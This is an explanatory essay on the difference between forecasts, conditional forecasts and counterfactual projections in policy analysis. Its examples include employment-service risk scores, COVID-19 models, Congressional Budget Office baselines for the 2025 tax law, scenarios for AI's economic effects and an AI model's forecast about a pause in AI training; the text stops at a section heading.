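# Counterfactual projections from predictive models in policy and public deliberation

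## Forecasts, projections and the choices they depend on

A predictive model is a procedure, usually statistical, for using information available today to estimate something nobody yet knows, such as how many people will catch influenza this winter, how much a government will owe in ten years, or whether a particular person will find work. Governments consult such models when they choose between courses of action, and journalists and campaigners cite the results when they argue about the choice. The outcome being predicted often depends on that choice. US government debt in 2036, for example, depends partly on taxes that Congress has not yet voted on. Two economists who agree about how the economy works can therefore publish very different debt figures if one tries to predict what Congress will do and the other assumes that current law will stay the same.

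The economist who guessed made a forecast, while the one who assumed present law made a counterfactual projection, which is an estimate of what would happen under a policy that the modeller specifies. The two figures look alike, and much of the confusion about predictions in politics comes from mistaking one for the other.

### The terms

A *policy* is a course of action open to a government or other decision-maker, including doing nothing new. The *outcome* is whatever people want to know about afterwards, such as deaths, debt or months out of work. A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, so it must include a guess, stated or not, about which policy the decision-maker will follow. A *projection*, short for counterfactual projection, is a statement of what would happen if the decision-maker followed a specified policy, whether or not she ever does. The word "prediction"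 covers both forecasts and projections.

Projections are most useful in sets, where the projection for one policy usually serves as the *baseline* for comparing the others. In budgeting, the baseline is normally current law. In its outlook for 2026 to 2036, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projected that if laws on taxes and spending generally stayed unchanged, the federal deficit would be $1.9 trillion in fiscal year 2026 and federal debt would be 120 percent of GDP in 2036. Readers can use this baseline without believing that Congress will leave the tax code unchanged for a decade. *Current Services Estimates*, a chapter of the President's budget for 2027, describes its own baseline as a benchmark for measuring the size of proposed changes, not a prediction of how the annual budget process will end.

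A *scenario* is a set of stated assumptions about the future that a projection is based on. The assumptions may concern policy or things nobody controls, such as the arrival of a new virus variant. The people who write scenarios usually attach no probability to them.

The word "counterfactual" can mislead because it ordinarily refers to the past, to what would have happened had someone acted differently. *Counterfactuals for the Future* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2022) notes that technical writing often describes it that way too. The paper sets out a forward-looking use, for choosing between treatments, which suits cases where the individual characteristics missing from the model stay fairly stable. Climate scientists already apply the word to the future. A glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2014) describes baseline scenarios, which assume no climate measures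 beyond those in force or already planned, as "counterfactual constructions" and not as predictions. The broad sense is useful for policy because an option becomes contrary to fact only when a government decides against it, while the question of what it would bring is the same sort of question before and after the decision.

### Two workers and a training course

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) takes its running example from a stylised version of a recent case in Austria. At a public employment service, an algorithm scores newly unemployed people by their risk of long-term unemployment, and caseworkers use the scores to decide who gets one of a limited number of training places. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difficulty.

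Suppose two people have just lost their jobs. Worker A has a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without training and a 35% risk with it. Worker B's risks are 40% without training and 25% with it. In the past, the employment office has trained 10% of people like A and 80% of people like B.

Statisticians call the outcome that a person would have under one given policy a *potential outcome*. Let Y(1) stand for a worker's outcome with training and Y(0) for her outcome without it, where the outcome is 1 if she becomes long-term unemployed and 0 if she does not. Let D record what the office does: D is 1 if it trains her and 0 if it does not. Then what actually happens to her, Y, is

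Y = Y(1)D + Y(0)(1 − D).

If the office trains her, the second term drops out and Y equals Y(1); otherwise, the first drops out and Y equals Y(0). Nobody observes both potential outcomes for the same person at the same moment, which makes them hard to estimate.

Analysts fit an ordinary risk model to past records of Y. Those records already contain the office's decisions, so the model's output is an average of the two potential outcomes, with the office's past habits as the weights:

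- Worker A: 0.10 × 35% + 0.90 × 60% = 57.5%
- Worker B: 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 40% = 28%

(The sum works this simply only if, among people like A, those whom the office trained were otherwise no different from those it did not.)

| | Risk without training | Risk with training | Share trained in the past | Forecast | Reduction from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 60% | 35% | 10% | 57.5% | 25 points |
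| Worker B | 40% | 25% | 80% | 28% | 15 points |

According to the projections, training lowers A's risk of long-term unemployment by 25 percentage points and B's by only 15, so A would benefit more from a place. A caseworker who sees only the forecasts, 57.5% for A and 28% for B, might well think A's case close to hopeless and save the place for someone with better prospects. Suppose the office has 100 people like A, 100 like B, and 100 training places. With no training, about 100 of the 200 people would become long-term unemployed. That number falls to 85 if the places go to the Bs and to 75 if they go to the As.

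Nobody can work out the projections for A from her forecast, even knowing that the office trained 10% of people like her. A forecast of 57.5% is consistent with training being worthless, so that A's risk is 57.5% with or without it. It is also consistent with training always working, so that the risk is zero for people who are trained and about 64% for everyone else. Training A would make sense only in the second case.

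Past decisions also widen the gap between the two workers' forecasts, because the office has treated people like A and people like B differently. The forecasts are 29.5 points apart, but the workers' risks would be 20 points apart if the office trained neither of them and 10 if it trained both. Zezulka and Genin report a similar pattern in Swiss administrative data, where high-risk workers were less likely to get into the most effective programmes, though they stood to benefit most.

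The forecast is still correct as long as the office carries on as before. In that case, 57.5% of people like A will become long-term unemployed, and a gambler or an insurer could safely use the figure. If the office began to train 90% of them, the correct forecast would drop to 37.5%, though nothing about A had changed. Zezulka and Genin explain the problem in terms of how a listener understands "this person is high risk". She may take it to mean "high risk, whatever you do" or "high risk, unless you intervene", but the standard model supports neither reading. Its output means "high risk, if you proceed as usual", which is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to proceed as usual.

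The same mistake can also cause false reassurance. Zezulka and Genin's other case is a Pittsburgh study in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight into intensive care. Their forecast was therefore close to Y(1), the outcome with treatment. A doctor who mistook it for Y(0), the outcome without treatment, would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

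### How epidemiologists and philosophers draw the line

*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held. Good forecasts and projections both include probabilities, but a projection's probabilities assume that its conditions hold. Modellers do not usually estimate how likely those conditions are.

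Runge and colleagues distinguish interventions, which some decision-maker at least partly controls, from uncertainties, which no decision-maker controls. The classification depends on the audience, so a vaccine recommendation is an intervention for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but an uncertainty for a hospital. The researchers classified 17 rounds of work by the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has combined projections from many modelling teams since December 2020. Three rounds compared interventions with one another, and six varied both an intervention and an uncertainty. The other eight, nearly half, varied only uncertainties, so their scenarios could help hospitals prepare but did not compare policies.

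Runge and colleagues also observe that a well-chosen set of scenarios can be turned into a forecast by assigning each a probability and taking the weighted average. In the Worker A example, the scenarios are "trained" and "not trained", with weights of 10% and 90%. The projections cannot be recovered from the forecast alone. This is a fairly strong reason to ask modellers for projections when the policy is still open, since anyone who also wants a forecast can add her own weights.

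In philosophy the current usage goes back to two short 2021 papers on the pandemic, which Zezulka and Genin credit for the term "projection". One of them, Schroeder's *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021), discusses a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which the White House cited in spring 2020. In early April the model projected about 60,000 American deaths in the first wave. By the end of May 107,000 people had died, and critics had long since dismissed the model. But the IHME had assumed that every state would impose strict stay-at-home orders, close schools and non-essential businesses, and severely limit travel, all until 30 May. Much of the country never did so. If the 60,000 was a projection for a country under full distancing, the actual death toll could not refute it. Instead, provided the model was right, the difference between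 the two figures would mean that about 47,000 more people had died by the end of May than would have under full distancing.

It is less clear whether the IHME's figure was in fact a projection. Schroeder argues that it was, because the heading on the model's website included the words "assuming full social distancing through May 2020" and the IHME did not argue that the states would comply. But the institute's director defended the work as a forecast, and Fuller (2021), in *What are the COVID-19 models modeling (philosophically speaking)?*, supports that reading on the grounds that the team issued a single figure, after most states had already locked down. He contrasts it with Imperial College London's work of March 2020, which estimated over 2 million American deaths in an unmitigated epidemic and far fewer under aggressive suppression. Those estimates were plainly projections, because there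 were several and each assumed a different policy.

Even on Schroeder's reading, the IHME figure was of limited help in choosing a policy because it covered only one option. The White House used it to support a short extension of much milder measures, which the model did not cover, and Schroeder calls this a misuse. Similarly, knowing that A's risk with training is 35% is of limited help to a caseworker who does not know what the risk would be without training.

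Fuller's deeper worry is that every model rests on assumptions, so perhaps no model's prediction is unconditional. He suggests that the distinction may lie in how people use a model's output, since they can state the condition or omit it. Runge and colleagues grant that forecasts also have assumptions, but they locate the difference in intent. A forecaster tries to include her uncertainty about the assumptions in the forecast, while someone making a projection keeps the conditions of interest separate. That seems enough to preserve the distinction for policy questions, because although all predictions are conditional on something, one can still ask whether the modeller fixed the policy or guessed what it would be.

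Schroeder also explains that a hospital administrator buying ventilators needs a forecast, because she has to know how many patients will arrive and her purchase will not change how many people fall ill. A governor deciding whether to order distancing needs a projection instead. Any forecast of deaths in his state has to include a guess about his own decision, which he does not need a modeller to predict.

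Schroeder took his terms from demography, citing 1972 work by Nathan Keyfitz, and demographers had already found that the distinction can be used to avoid responsibility. *Beyond Six Billion*, a 2000 report from the US National Academies, quotes a demographic dictionary in which projections are "in general purely formal calculations" that develop the implications of their assumptions. A projection in that sense can be wrong only through an arithmetic error, as *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* points out, but the planner who receives it treats it as a forecast. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, described this as a division of responsibility in which the statistical agency is responsible only for working out its assumptions, and the user for believing the result. The projections that matter for policy have to meet a higher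 standard than correct arithmetic. "A's risk would be 35% with training" is a claim about the world, and it can be false even if the office never trains her.

Different fields also use these terms differently. At a workshop recorded in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London used "projection" for an extrapolation that holds present conditions constant and "scenario" for one in which they change. By the definitions above, both are projections, and his "projection" is close to a baseline.

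Readers of a figure like 57.5% or 60,000 should ask what it predicts, how people's responses to it might affect the outcome, and whose decisions it can inform. It may describe what someone expects to happen, what would happen under a stated policy, or what to expect on learning that a government has adopted the policy. The last of these is a conditional forecast, which is easily mistaken for a projection. A caseworker who gives up on A because of her score helps to make the prediction come true. Two caseworkers may also disagree about whether a training place should go to whoever gains most from it or to whoever would be worst off without it. If they see both columns of risks, they can find that they both want to train A in this case.

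## Forecasting which policy will be adopted, or assuming one

To estimate US government debt in 2036, an analyst can put a probability on each tax bill Congress might pass, or choose a policy by a fixed rule and work out the debt that would result. The better approach depends on who will use the estimate.

### Who needs to guess the policy

In June 2025 Congress was close to passing a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bill required states to pay part of the cost of food benefits and ended an exemption that let importers bring in low-value goods duty-free. In its estimate of the final law, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) listed these provisions among those that would cost states and private firms the most.

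A state budget director had no vote on the bill but had to plan around it, so she needed to know how likely it was to pass and in what form. So did importers, investors in government bonds, foreign finance ministries, and any household wondering whether its income tax would rise in January. None of them could do much about federal tax policy, so for them it was an uncertainty, in Runge and colleagues' sense of the word, and a forecast was the right thing to ask for.

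The form in which a policy passes matters as well as the probability that it passes. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated on 28 June that the Senate's text would leave 11.8 million more people without health insurance in 2034. The estimate for the version that became law six days later was 10 million. A forecaster who was certain in June that the bill would pass could still have been wrong about its effect on coverage by almost two million people.

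A senator about to vote on the bill needed to predict what other people would do, but had little use for a forecast of her own vote. If she voted no, the effect depended on whether the bill died or the party's leaders came back a week later with a slightly different one. This was hard to judge even days beforehand. On 29 June, after the bill survived a procedural vote by 51 to 49, the Associated Press (2025) described the path ahead as "fraught", but the President signed the bill on 4 July.

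Most bills are easy to predict because most fail. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), John Nay counted nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 became law. Someone who answered "no" to every bill would have been right more than 96% of the time but would have missed all those that became law. A claim of 96% accuracy in predicting legislation therefore means little unless we know which bills the test included. The useful test is whether a forecaster can separate the few bills with a serious chance from the rest, and whether bills she gives a 70% chance pass about 70% of the time. Nay also found that when a bill is first introduced, facts about its context, such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party, predict its fate better than its wording does. Later, the latest wording becomes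 the better predictor, and a model that uses both does best throughout.

### Five readings of "high risk"

People who can influence an outcome often hear forecasts of it and may misinterpret them. Zezulka and Genin distinguish five readings of a statement that a patient is at high or low risk, including the two ways a caseworker might misread "high risk". In the table, Y(0) is the patient's risk of death if the doctor does not intervene, and Y(1) is the risk if she does.

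| Name | What the doctor hears | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molliative | Low risk, whatever you do | Low | Low |
| Preemptive | Low risk, unless you intervene | Low | High |
| Fatalistic | High risk, whatever you do | High | High |
| Hortative | High risk, unless you intervene | High | Low |
| Contemplative | High (or low) risk, if you proceed as usual | Unknown | Unknown |

The doctor can act on any of the readings in the top four rows. Under the hortative reading, she should treat the patient. Under the preemptive reading, she should send him home, perhaps because he is frail and likely to catch an infection on the ward. Under the molliative and fatalistic readings, treatment makes little difference, so she can give the bed to someone else. The contemplative reading, which is the only one an ordinary risk model supports, just describes what usually happens to patients like this one,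 given what doctors usually do for them.

In the Pittsburgh pneumonia study, where asthmatics looked low-risk because of the intensive care they had been getting, a doctor could go wrong by confusing the readings. Some invented numbers make the mistake easier to see. Suppose that an asthmatic with pneumonia has a 20% risk of dying if the hospital sends him home and a 4% risk in intensive care, and that hospitals have been sending 95% of such patients to intensive care. The model's forecast is then

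0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%.

Suppose also that the doctor admits anyone whose risk is above 10%. She sees the forecast of 4.8%, mistakes it for the patient's risk without admission, and sends him home, where his risk is 20%. The forecast was accurate as long as nobody used it to decide whom to admit.

In this case, Zezulka and Genin would have the modellers report Y(0), the risk without admission. The doctor can then keep her 10% rule and will admit the asthmatic, whose predicted risk is now 20%. The projection has to be for the right option, though. Zezulka and Genin discuss a suggestion by Tal (2023), who identifies a similar problem but would have the model predict how patients fare under ideal treatment. That would not help the doctor decide whom to admit, because she needs to know what happens to a patient who goes home.

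Zezulka and Genin doubt that adding a warning to the forecast would be enough, because listeners who have a decision to make will infer a comparison even when the speaker does not intend one. If a modeller tells a doctor that a patient is at high risk "if you don't admit her", the doctor will assume that admission would help. To prevent this, the modeller has to add that the patient would be no better off in hospital, which means giving both projections.

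The same ambiguity affects forecasts about policy. Suppose a newspaper reports a 90% chance that a bill will pass. An opponent may take this in the fatalistic sense and stay home, or in the hortative sense and start calling senators. The forecaster probably meant it in the contemplative sense, that bills in this position pass nine times out of ten when everyone involved, including opponents, behaves about as usual. That is useful to an importer, but the opponent needs to know how far a campaign would lower the 90%, which the forecast does not include.

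### Can a decision-maker predict her own decision?

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher who wrote on decision theory, defended a stronger version of the claim that a senator does not need a forecast of her own vote. He held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person who is still deciding what to do cannot coherently assign probabilities to her own options.

One argument for this concerns bets. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the price she would pay for a bet on it. If the senator says there is a 30% chance that she will vote yes, she should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if she does. But once she owns the ticket, she can win the $100 by voting yes. The price she would pay therefore depends on how much she cares about the vote compared with the money, and does not measure how likely she thinks she is to vote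 yes.

Levi also argued that an act one is certain not to perform is not an option. Suppose the senator is certain that she will choose rationally, and she can see that voting no is best. Then she is certain that she will not vote yes, so on Levi's view voting no is her only option. The rules of rational choice would have no alternative to rule out, and it would make no sense to say that she had chosen well.

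Alan Hájek rejects Levi's thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and answers the main arguments for it. He replies to the argument about bets that they measure belief imperfectly. Offering someone a bet can change the event in question in many other cases, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs about those events. It is also hard to see why the senator would lose her knowledge of herself when she starts to deliberate. If she has voted with her party 95 times out of 100, her colleagues can use that record to predict her next vote, and so could she the day before she began to think about it. She still has the same record while she is deciding.

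Hájek seems right, contrary to Levi, that someone deciding how to vote can coherently assign a probability to her own choice. This hardly matters for policy purposes, because a 95% chance that she will vote yes gives her no reason to do so.

An important exception is a decision whose results depend on what the same person or institution will do later. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes and set many of the cuts to expire at the end of 2025. Any member who wanted to know how that law would affect the national debt had to guess whether Congress would let those cuts expire. The same issue arose in 2025, when members fought over whether to assume that the cuts would expire or continue.

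### Fixing the policy by rule

Federal law sets the assumptions for the CBO's baseline. In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII*, a letter to Senator Jeff Merkley discussed further below, the agency's director cites two statutes, from 1974 and 1985, that do this. Broadly, they require the CBO to assume that current law will stay in place. As a result, the nonpartisan agency doesn't have to predict what the politicians it works for will do, and it measures every bill against the same baseline.

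A rule like this still involves judgement about what counts as no change. The 1985 Act requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to assume that large benefit programmes, such as food benefits, continue after their legal authority expires, but that most temporary tax cuts end on schedule. The law can also change while analysts are working. When the CBO estimated the effects of a law passed in July 2025, it agreed with the budget committees to take account of court decisions and administrative actions only up to 10 April.

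Britain has a stricter rule. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic and budget outlook, to take the government's policies into account where they are relevant and forbids it from considering the effects of alternative policies. The OBR calls its results forecasts, but with respect to policy they are projections, because the OBR has to accept the policy the government supplies.

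From 2011 to 2025, British governments kept a stated policy of raising fuel duty with inflation, but every year they froze or cut it. The Office for Budget Responsibility had to keep counting revenue from future rises that few people expected. A minister could therefore meet a borrowing target on paper with money that the Treasury was unlikely to collect.

The ban on analysing alternative policies keeps the OBR out of party politics, but voters get an official projection only for the government's plans. In the US, the CBO estimates the cost of competing bills for Congress, and in the Netherlands an official bureau does the same for rival parties' programmes before elections.

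### The two prices of the 2025 tax law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act made many of the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent, added new ones, and cut spending, mostly on health. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $3.394 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034, relative to its January 2025 baseline, which assumed that the 2017 cuts would expire. Revenue would fall by about $4.5 trillion and spending by about $1.1 trillion.

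Senate Republicans had also asked for a score against a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that the 2017 tax cuts continue. Against that baseline, the CBO found that the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*. Most of the difference from the main estimate comes from taxes. Accounting Today's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* reports that revenue would fall by $849 billion on this baseline, about a fifth of the drop in the main estimate.

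The two scores can look like two opinions about the economy, but they come from the same agency and rest on practically the same estimate of deficits under the new law. A score is a subtraction:

score = deficits under the law − deficits under the baseline

The two scores differ only in which baseline is subtracted. The difference between them, 3.4 − (−0.4), or about $3.8 trillion, is therefore the cost of continuing the 2017 cuts and doing nothing else. With that figure, one can compare all three policies with either baseline.

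| Policy | Change in deficits, 2025–2034, against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Let the 2017 cuts expire | 0 | −$3.8 trillion |
| Continue them and do nothing else | +$3.8 trillion | 0 |
| Enact the 2025 law | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |

The two columns differ only in which policy they count as zero. In both, the new law costs $3.4 trillion more than letting the cuts expire and $0.4 trillion less than continuing them. The Congressional Budget Office scored the Senate's version as a saving of $508 billion. *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a watchdog group, explains that the bill would add about $500 billion less to deficits than extending all the expiring cuts. A headline that says "saves $500 billion" omits the comparison with extending the cuts.

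The choice of baseline matters partly because of a Senate rule. Under reconciliation, the Senate can pass some budget bills by a simple majority, but a senator can object to provisions that add to deficits beyond the years the budget covers, and it takes 60 votes to overrule the objection. Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked the CBO about the part of the bill that contained the tax cuts. The reply, Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025), gives estimates against two baselines. Against the January baseline, that part of the bill would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over the decade and would keep adding to them after 2034. Against the Senate's baseline, it would save $0.3 trillion and would not add to deficits after 2034. With the Senate's baseline, Republicans could make the tax cuts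 permanent without any Democratic votes.

The Republican case has some merit. People had been paying the 2017 rates for more than seven years, and most of them would not see an extension as a tax cut. It is also odd that the CBO must assume a food programme will continue after its legal authority expires but may not assume the same of a tax rate. If the baseline is meant to reflect what Congress will probably do, current policy was arguably the better guess, since few politicians in either party wanted all of the 2017 cuts to end.

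Opponents thought the method hid the cost of extending the tax cuts. Democrats and economists called it "magic math", according to the Associated Press, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget said current law was the more appropriate baseline. One good argument for their view is that the alternative baseline did not continue everything that was about to end. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjusted it to extend 26 provisions of the 2017 tax act, but not the extra health-insurance subsidies due to lapse at the same time. Another good argument is that if Congress can treat extending the cuts as free, their cost after 2025 never appears in any estimate, because the official estimate in 2017 assumed they would expire.

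The argument about history seems decisive for holding Congress to account. Congress could have done nothing in 2025, and the cuts would have ended. A legislator who wants to know what her vote will bring about should compare the bill with that option, unless she has good reason to think that a different bill would extend the cuts anyway. In that case she is forecasting her colleagues' behaviour, and it would be better to state the forecast openly than to build it into the baseline.

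Projections that assume current law can also mislead people who read them as forecasts. The Pay-As-You-Go Act orders automatic spending cuts when new laws add to deficits. In July 2025 the House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) wrote in *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* that the tax law "imposes half a trillion dollars in Medicare cuts" through this mechanism. That was a reasonable projection under the law at the time. But Congress soon passed a spending act that reset the running Pay-As-You-Go totals to zero, and the White House (2026) reported that it did not need to order any cuts for fiscal year 2026.

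### Scenarios for AI, with and without a policy response

With a tax bill, the competing policies are at least written down. It is harder to say what "no change in policy" means for a large economic shock that has not happened yet, such as one that artificial intelligence might cause.

The AI company Anthropic released *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page also known as the Econ Scenario Explorer, in September 2026. Readers enter their expectations about AI, such as how many tasks it will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and an economic model turns them into figures for the United States in 2030. The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, which AI can help workers do or take over. In the model, workers who lose office and professional jobs have to look for work elsewhere, which takes time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*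 (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics and three scenarios, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | GDP | Workers' share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | +8.3% | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | +32.4% | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

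The last column, GDP multiplied by the workers' share, barely changes between scenarios. In the extreme scenario the country produces about $10 trillion more than in the modest one, and workers as a group get none of it. Pay in the occupations exposed to AI ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five of those workers is unemployed, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher.

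The scenarios in this table differ only in what AI can do, how fast people adopt it and how much it disrupts work. Anthropic lists policy responses among the things the model leaves out, along with business cycles and financial disruptions. So the explorer shows what different kinds of AI would do to an economy in which the government does not react. In this respect it resembles the rounds of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub that varied only things no decision-maker controlled. The table is not evidence for a particular policy, such as higher taxes on capital or better support for people who lose their jobs, and the explorer cannot show whether wage subsidies would work better than retraining in any of the scenarios.

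The missing policy response also makes the extreme scenario a doubtful forecast, even for someone who expects AI to be that capable. If nearly a fifth of office and professional workers were unemployed, Congress would be under heavy pressure to act, and its actions would change the figures. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

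The survey that came with the explorer needs similar care. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it, how much more productive it would make them, how much it would do by itself, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. Korinek and colleagues entered the median answer to each question into their model, which calculated that GDP in 2030 would be 10% higher than without AI and that unemployment would be around 5%, close to the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario. The respondents did not predict GDP or unemployment themselves, so the results depend on the model as well as on public opinion. The results also leave out whatever the respondents expected the government to do.

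*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) does include policy. Elmendorf is a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and the paper starts from its long-term projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. The paper then adds four scenarios for AI. In these, productivity means total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, and job losses are a share of the labour force.

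| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Job losses | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, change in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | −39 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | −49 |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | −49 |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | −49 |

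All the debt figures assume no change in fiscal policy. In the permanent-displacement scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the other three, but the effect on debt is only 49 points because the extra income goes entirely to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 15% on capital income, compared with 25.9% on the income of the top fifth in general. If capital and labour in the top fifth shared the gains, debt would be 94 points lower and a smaller share of GDP than it is now.

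Dynan and colleagues question even the 39 points. Only 2 come from higher revenue as a share of GDP, and 7 come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 appear because government spending grows more slowly than the economy. Under current law, pensions rise only with prices after retirement, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. Spending that Congress sets each year would shrink from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

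Dynan and colleagues ask whether most people would regard that as a continuation of current policy. The dispute over the 2017 tax cuts involved a similar ambiguity, since continuing a policy can mean keeping either the text of the law or what people get from it the same. History suggests that Congress tends to do the latter. Federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and neither has spending on most programmes apart from Social Security and health care, though the record for defence covers three decades. If Congress continues this way, part of the projected improvement in the debt will not happen. The current-law figure is still a valid projection, but the record is a good reason not to use it as a forecast.

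Dynan and colleagues then describe what Congress might do in each scenario. When AI destroys some jobs and creates others, one option is wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference if they have to take a worse-paid job. An earlier federal programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. Government training schemes have had more mixed results, and the most successful courses prepare people for particular industries in which local employers are hiring. For permanent displacement, the options also include public jobs, a universal basic income, higher taxes on capital and a national investment fund.

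This comes closer to comparing policies than the explorer does, but the evidence on the options comes mostly from past programmes and does not include comparable debt and employment figures for each option in each scenario. Because nobody knows which scenario will occur, Dynan and colleagues particularly value policies that would do well in several. Unemployment insurance partly fits that description, because the office that pays it does not have to establish whether AI cost the claimant her job. But it generally lasts only 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation, and paying it for longer would make looking for work less urgent.

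## Why a conditional forecast is not a projection

Economists' scenarios for AI mostly leave out how governments might respond, such as by passing a law that pauses the training of the most advanced AI systems. In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, asked Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage if the US enacted such a pause before the end of the year, and if it did not. Opus 5 put the chance at about 62% with a pause and 8% without. Most people would take this to mean that a pause makes damage on that scale almost eight times as likely.

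Opus 5's explanation in FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* does not support that reading. Opus 5 gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of becoming law, because the President and the Republican Congress favoured fast AI development. According to the explanation, they would change their minds within weeks only if something terrible happened, so a world with a pause is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". A disaster is likely in such a world with or without the pause.

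The 62% is therefore a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome on learning that a government has adopted a policy. This is written P(Y | A), where Y is the outcome and A is the policy's adoption. A projection gives the probability of the outcome if someone brings the policy about, written P(Y | do(A)). The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised the "do" to distinguish making something happen from seeing it happen. In potential-outcomes notation, P(Y | do(A)) is the probability that Y(1) equals 1.

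### An invented model of the pause

A small model shows how a policy that lowers risk can produce forecasts like Opus 5's. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance that Congress pauses training | Disaster risk with a pause | Disaster risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 5% | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| No shock | 95% | 0.3% | 4% | 5% |

The pause reduces the risk in both rows. In a set of 100,000 possible futures, 5,000 contain a shock. Congress pauses training in 1,250 of those and in 285 of the other 95,000. That makes 1,535 futures with a pause, or 1.5% of the total. A disaster happens in 75% of the 1,250 and 4% of the 285, for a total of about 949. The conditional forecast given a pause is 949 divided by 1,535, or 62%.

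Congress does nothing in the remaining 98,465 futures. Of these, only 3,750 contain a shock and about 7,736 contain a disaster, so the conditional forecast of disaster given no pause is about 8%.

To get the projections, suppose instead that Congress pauses training in all 100,000 futures, and then that it does so in none. The number of shocks stays the same:

- With a pause: 0.05 × 75% + 0.95 × 4% = 7.6%
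- Without a pause: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.8%

The pause lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, while the conditional forecasts are 54 points apart in the other direction. Both calculations use the same disaster risks from the table and differ only in how much weight they give to the shock. If s stands for the situation, shock or no shock, then

P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, s) × P(s | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, s) × P(s)

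About 81% of the futures with a pause contain a shock, P(s | A), compared with 5% of all futures, P(s). The shock is a *confounder*, something that affects both which policy a government adopts and how things turn out. If Congress decided by coin toss, shocks would be equally common with and without a pause, and the conditional forecasts would equal the projections.

A reader cannot even tell from Opus 5's two numbers whether a pause helps. Suppose that after a shock the risk is 75% with or without a pause, and that otherwise a pause raises it from 5% to 6%. The conditional forecasts still round to 62% and 8%, but a pause now increases the overall risk from 8.5% to about 9.5%. Choosing between the two versions requires some knowledge of what a pause does, which the forecasts do not provide.

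An insurer who has heard only that Congress has paused AI training should still raise her estimate of the risk to 62%, because the law is evidence about the state of the world. But the policymaker in FutureSearch's example is deciding whether to back the law, and backing it will not cause the shock.

More accurate forecasters would not solve the problem, because the usual ways of rewarding accuracy favour the conditional forecast. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Judges can score a forecast about a world with a pause only if Congress passes one. In the invented model, a forecaster who says 62% can then expect a score of 0.24, while one who gives the correct projection of 7.6% can expect 0.53. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for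 Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) draws the corresponding distinction between forecasts that are observationally correct and those that are also counterfactually correct.

### Choosing policies by betting

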